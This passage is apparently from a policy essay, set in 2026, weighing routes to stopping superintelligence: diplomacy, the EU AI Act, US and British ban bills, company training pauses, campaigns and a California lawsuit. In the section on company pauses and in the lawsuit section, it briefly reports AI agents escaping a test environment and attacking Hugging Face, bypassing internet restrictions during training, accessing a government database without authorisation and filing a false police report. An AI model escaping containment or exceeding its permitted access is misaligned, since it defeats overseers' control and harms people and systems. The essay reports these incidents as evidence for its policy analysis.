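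Fourteen years of talks with the same named obstacle are much stronger evidence that cooperation is exhausted than one missed date. Even then, countries can try a different forum. When the same weapons convention failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada and like-minded states negotiated a ban outside it within about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still did a lot of good because most countries that had used landmines signed it. A similar treaty would do much less against superintelligence if the countries building it stayed out.

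### Laws and bills

Regulation has gone further than diplomacy.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a developer from training a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | No, but it can keep a model off the EU market |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
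| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | No |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before Congress, not passed | Yes, if enacted |
| British bill to prohibit superintelligence | Before Parliament, not passed | Yes, within Britain, if enacted |

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models there must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test models, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that trained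 a dangerous system in California and used it only inside the company would probably be beyond most of the Commission's powers. An order withdrawing a leading model would show that the Commission is ready to use these powers against a determined company, but losing a court case over the order would be a serious setback.

The two American state laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These laws could provide the domestic reporting that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs. But they are under pressure, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

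Trump's own measures are voluntary. In June 2026 he set up a process through which developers can share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord leaves the companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It could still be useful if an auditor publicly reported a breach, since Congress would then have evidence that self-policing hadn't worked.

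#### The bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American bill on 3 September, before its text was public, and unveiled it with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would then have to approve advanced systems before deployment. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

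The bill's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. The sponsors describe superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks (NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026)). Opponents could therefore argue that the bill would ban products already on sale, and a narrower definition would be easier to defend.

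*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Control changed in the November midterm elections. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions the Republicans' losses, and The Straits Times described the result as Democrats seizing Congress. The new members take their seats in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to introduce them again. Trump could still veto a ban, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

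A full ban is therefore unlikely before 2029, but the elections have improved the prospects of something weaker. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Vice-President JD Vance has told AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", so the administration isn't united in dismissing the danger. Still, the legislative route looks stalled. A committee vote on any binding limit would be the first sign of movement. If a Democratic Congress held no such vote in 2027, there would be a much stronger case that this route had failed, at least until the next presidential election.

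In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September with cross-party support. It would ban superintelligence in the country and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban. More than 70 parliamentarians soon urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it, according to ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Backbench bills seldom become law without government support, so Burnham's answer matters more than how many parliamentarians support the bill. Because the most powerful projects are in the United States and China, a British ban would reduce the danger mainly by setting an example and strengthening British diplomacy.

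### Pauses and pledges by companies

In July more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Sanders quoted that sentence when he announced his bill. Also in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other companies later reported incidents of their own.

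Some companies then slowed down. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused other training in which its most capable models could use tools. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

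These pauses show that a developer can stop costly work quickly when it is worried about its own systems, even with competitors close behind. This weakens the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But each company decided when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. No outsider could prolong a pause, and a delay of a few weeks is far from the halt that campaigners want. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its earlier pledge to pause. Sanders's office said in September that no company had taken meaningful steps, which was probably too harsh about the August pauses, but it was right that none of them lasted.

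#### The essay and the answers

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would then coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, posted that Amodei was right.

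Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, since Meta had delayed a model on its own when it had concerns. Trump told the UN that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". In November, Common Dreams reported that Zuckerberg had warned that superintelligence was arriving.

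The three leaders have so far agreed only on a direction, and none has publicly offered a conditional pause. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the findings that August, but the exercise did not limit what either could build. Coordination has progressed somewhat on evaluators but stalled on pace.

Such an offer would be the most informative development, especially one made to Meta or a Chinese developer. Evaluators already working inside the companies would make it easier to check. If those evaluators hadn't begun work by the spring, that would suggest the commitments were mainly public relations.

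Some people would reject coordinated pacing as insufficient even if it worked. Miotti argues that slowing down does nothing to prevent extinction, because everyone would reach the same system a little later. Amodei's supporters could reply that extra time lets researchers improve safety and governments negotiate a ban. That time is valuable only if someone uses it, as with time gained through violence meant to delay AI. Unlike violence, though, pacing doesn't turn the public against the people who ask for it.

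### Campaigns, polls and a lawsuit

The campaign for a ban has grown quickly. In an October 2025 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute is a campaigner, and the larger figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want better safety first. The survey also didn't measure how much people care, and voters may favour a ban but choose candidates for other reasons.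 In the midterms, voters from both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centres, but much of the local criticism was about pollution and noise.

PauseAI and ControlAI have worked most directly on legislators. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter released by PauseAI accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge. In September 2026, more than 70 backed ControlAI's much stronger demand for a ban, which Miotti says happened three days after Jacob Coxon's public warning when he left Anthropic. ControlAI has also shared a draft ban with congressional offices from both American parties. Miotti has an interest in describing this as momentum, but the signatures and the bills are public. Lawful campaigning is clearly winning attention, though it has not yet won a law. A candidate losing a seat over the issue would change that assessment more than a new poll would.

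#### The suit to freeze development

Nagle describes a November lawsuit in which four non-profit organisations, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a broad Californian law that lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices.

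Much of the complaint quotes the defendants. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes very badly and Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. According to the complaint, agents have already gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

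This route differs from the others because one judge could order a company to stop, but the obstacles are considerable. Private plaintiffs under this statute must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California courts can also decline such a case if it would require them to set complex economic policy, and a judge may well say that freezing an industry is a job for the legislature. Appeals could take years, although a court can order a temporary halt sooner if it thinks the plaintiffs are likely to win.

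The suit is still pending, so it counts as neither progress nor failure. If the court lets it proceed, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about incidents, which could help legislators even if the plaintiffs lose. If the court dismisses it because only a legislature can act, and legislatures still do nothing, campaigners would have part of the record of futile attempts that Washington state courts accept as relevant.

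### Faster than before, but still not binding

People who think cooperation is working can point out that nearly all of this is recent. At the start of 2026, the United States and China had no dialogue on AI under Trump. No bill to ban superintelligence was before the British Parliament, and Miotti calls the one introduced in September the first in the world. The European Commission could not yet fine a developer for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. By December all three had changed, and the leaders of rival companies had asked governments for rules. Anyone who had declared the routes to cooperation exhausted in January would have been proved wrong about several of them within nine months.

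Sceptics argue that governments and companies have mostly agreed to things that require little of them. The incident channel does not require either country to restrain a developer, the White House accord has no penalties, and the companies can end their pauses whenever they choose. The measures that would force a developer to stop are a bill facing a likely veto, a British bill without government backing, and a lawsuit at its first stage. Miotti could add that even the leaders who asked for a slower pace kept building.

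Both assessments are accurate, but they apply to different parts of the waiting rule. The first suggests that the chance of an agreement in a given year has risen and that it responds strongly to events, since most of the activity followed the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. The second is a warning not to mistake more activity for a sufficient result. A government that would accept inspected limits, strict testing and a reliable alarm has seen several of the first steps toward them, while one that counts only a verified halt as sufficient has seen little change in what is on offer.

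### The pace of AI and the pace of the routes

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives a rough measure of the pace of AI progress. It estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take humans, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

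If the length doubled every four months, it would more than triple between the Beijing summit in May and the Miami summit in December. The United States and China went from agreeing to talk to announcing guardrails that had no content in that time. The length would grow eightfold during the year that Guterres has given governments to develop a framework, and 64-fold during the two-year extension of the talks on autonomous weapons. Brazil's ambassador said after those talks that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and on these figures he was right.

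The length of the tasks AI systems can complete is only an indirect measure of danger, and the trend could slow or become harder to measure. A system that can do a week's programming is not necessarily beyond human control. The comparison also assumes that governments must keep pace with every improvement, but a limit on training would only have to take effect before a dangerous system is built. A good treaty in 2027 would matter more than many statements from 2026.

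The routes take very different amounts of time. OpenAI stopped some of its work within days of an incident, and a judge can grant a temporary order within weeks. A president can restrict chips or require testing by decree. Legislation usually takes a year or more, and most successful arms-control treaties took three to six years. The fast steps depend on one decision-maker, who can usually reverse them just as fast. The slow ones need many people to agree, which also makes them harder to undo. A plan that relied only on the fastest steps would therefore end up with company pauses, but waiting for the most durable ones might take too long.

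The fast steps could gain time for the slow ones. A six-month pause with inspections by the leading American and Chinese developers would cover the first months of the new Congress and at least one more round of talks between Washington and Beijing. Nobody has yet publicly offered such a pause.

The sooner a government expects the danger, the fewer events remain that could still reduce it. If it expects the danger in the summer of 2027, those events are the Miami summit, the opening months of the new Congress, early rulings in the lawsuit and whatever the companies decide. If it expects the danger in late 2028, it can add Guterres's deadline in November 2027 and Britain's year chairing the G20, when the foreign secretary has promised to put AI at the centre. The American presidential election also falls before then, though the winner won't take office until January 2029.
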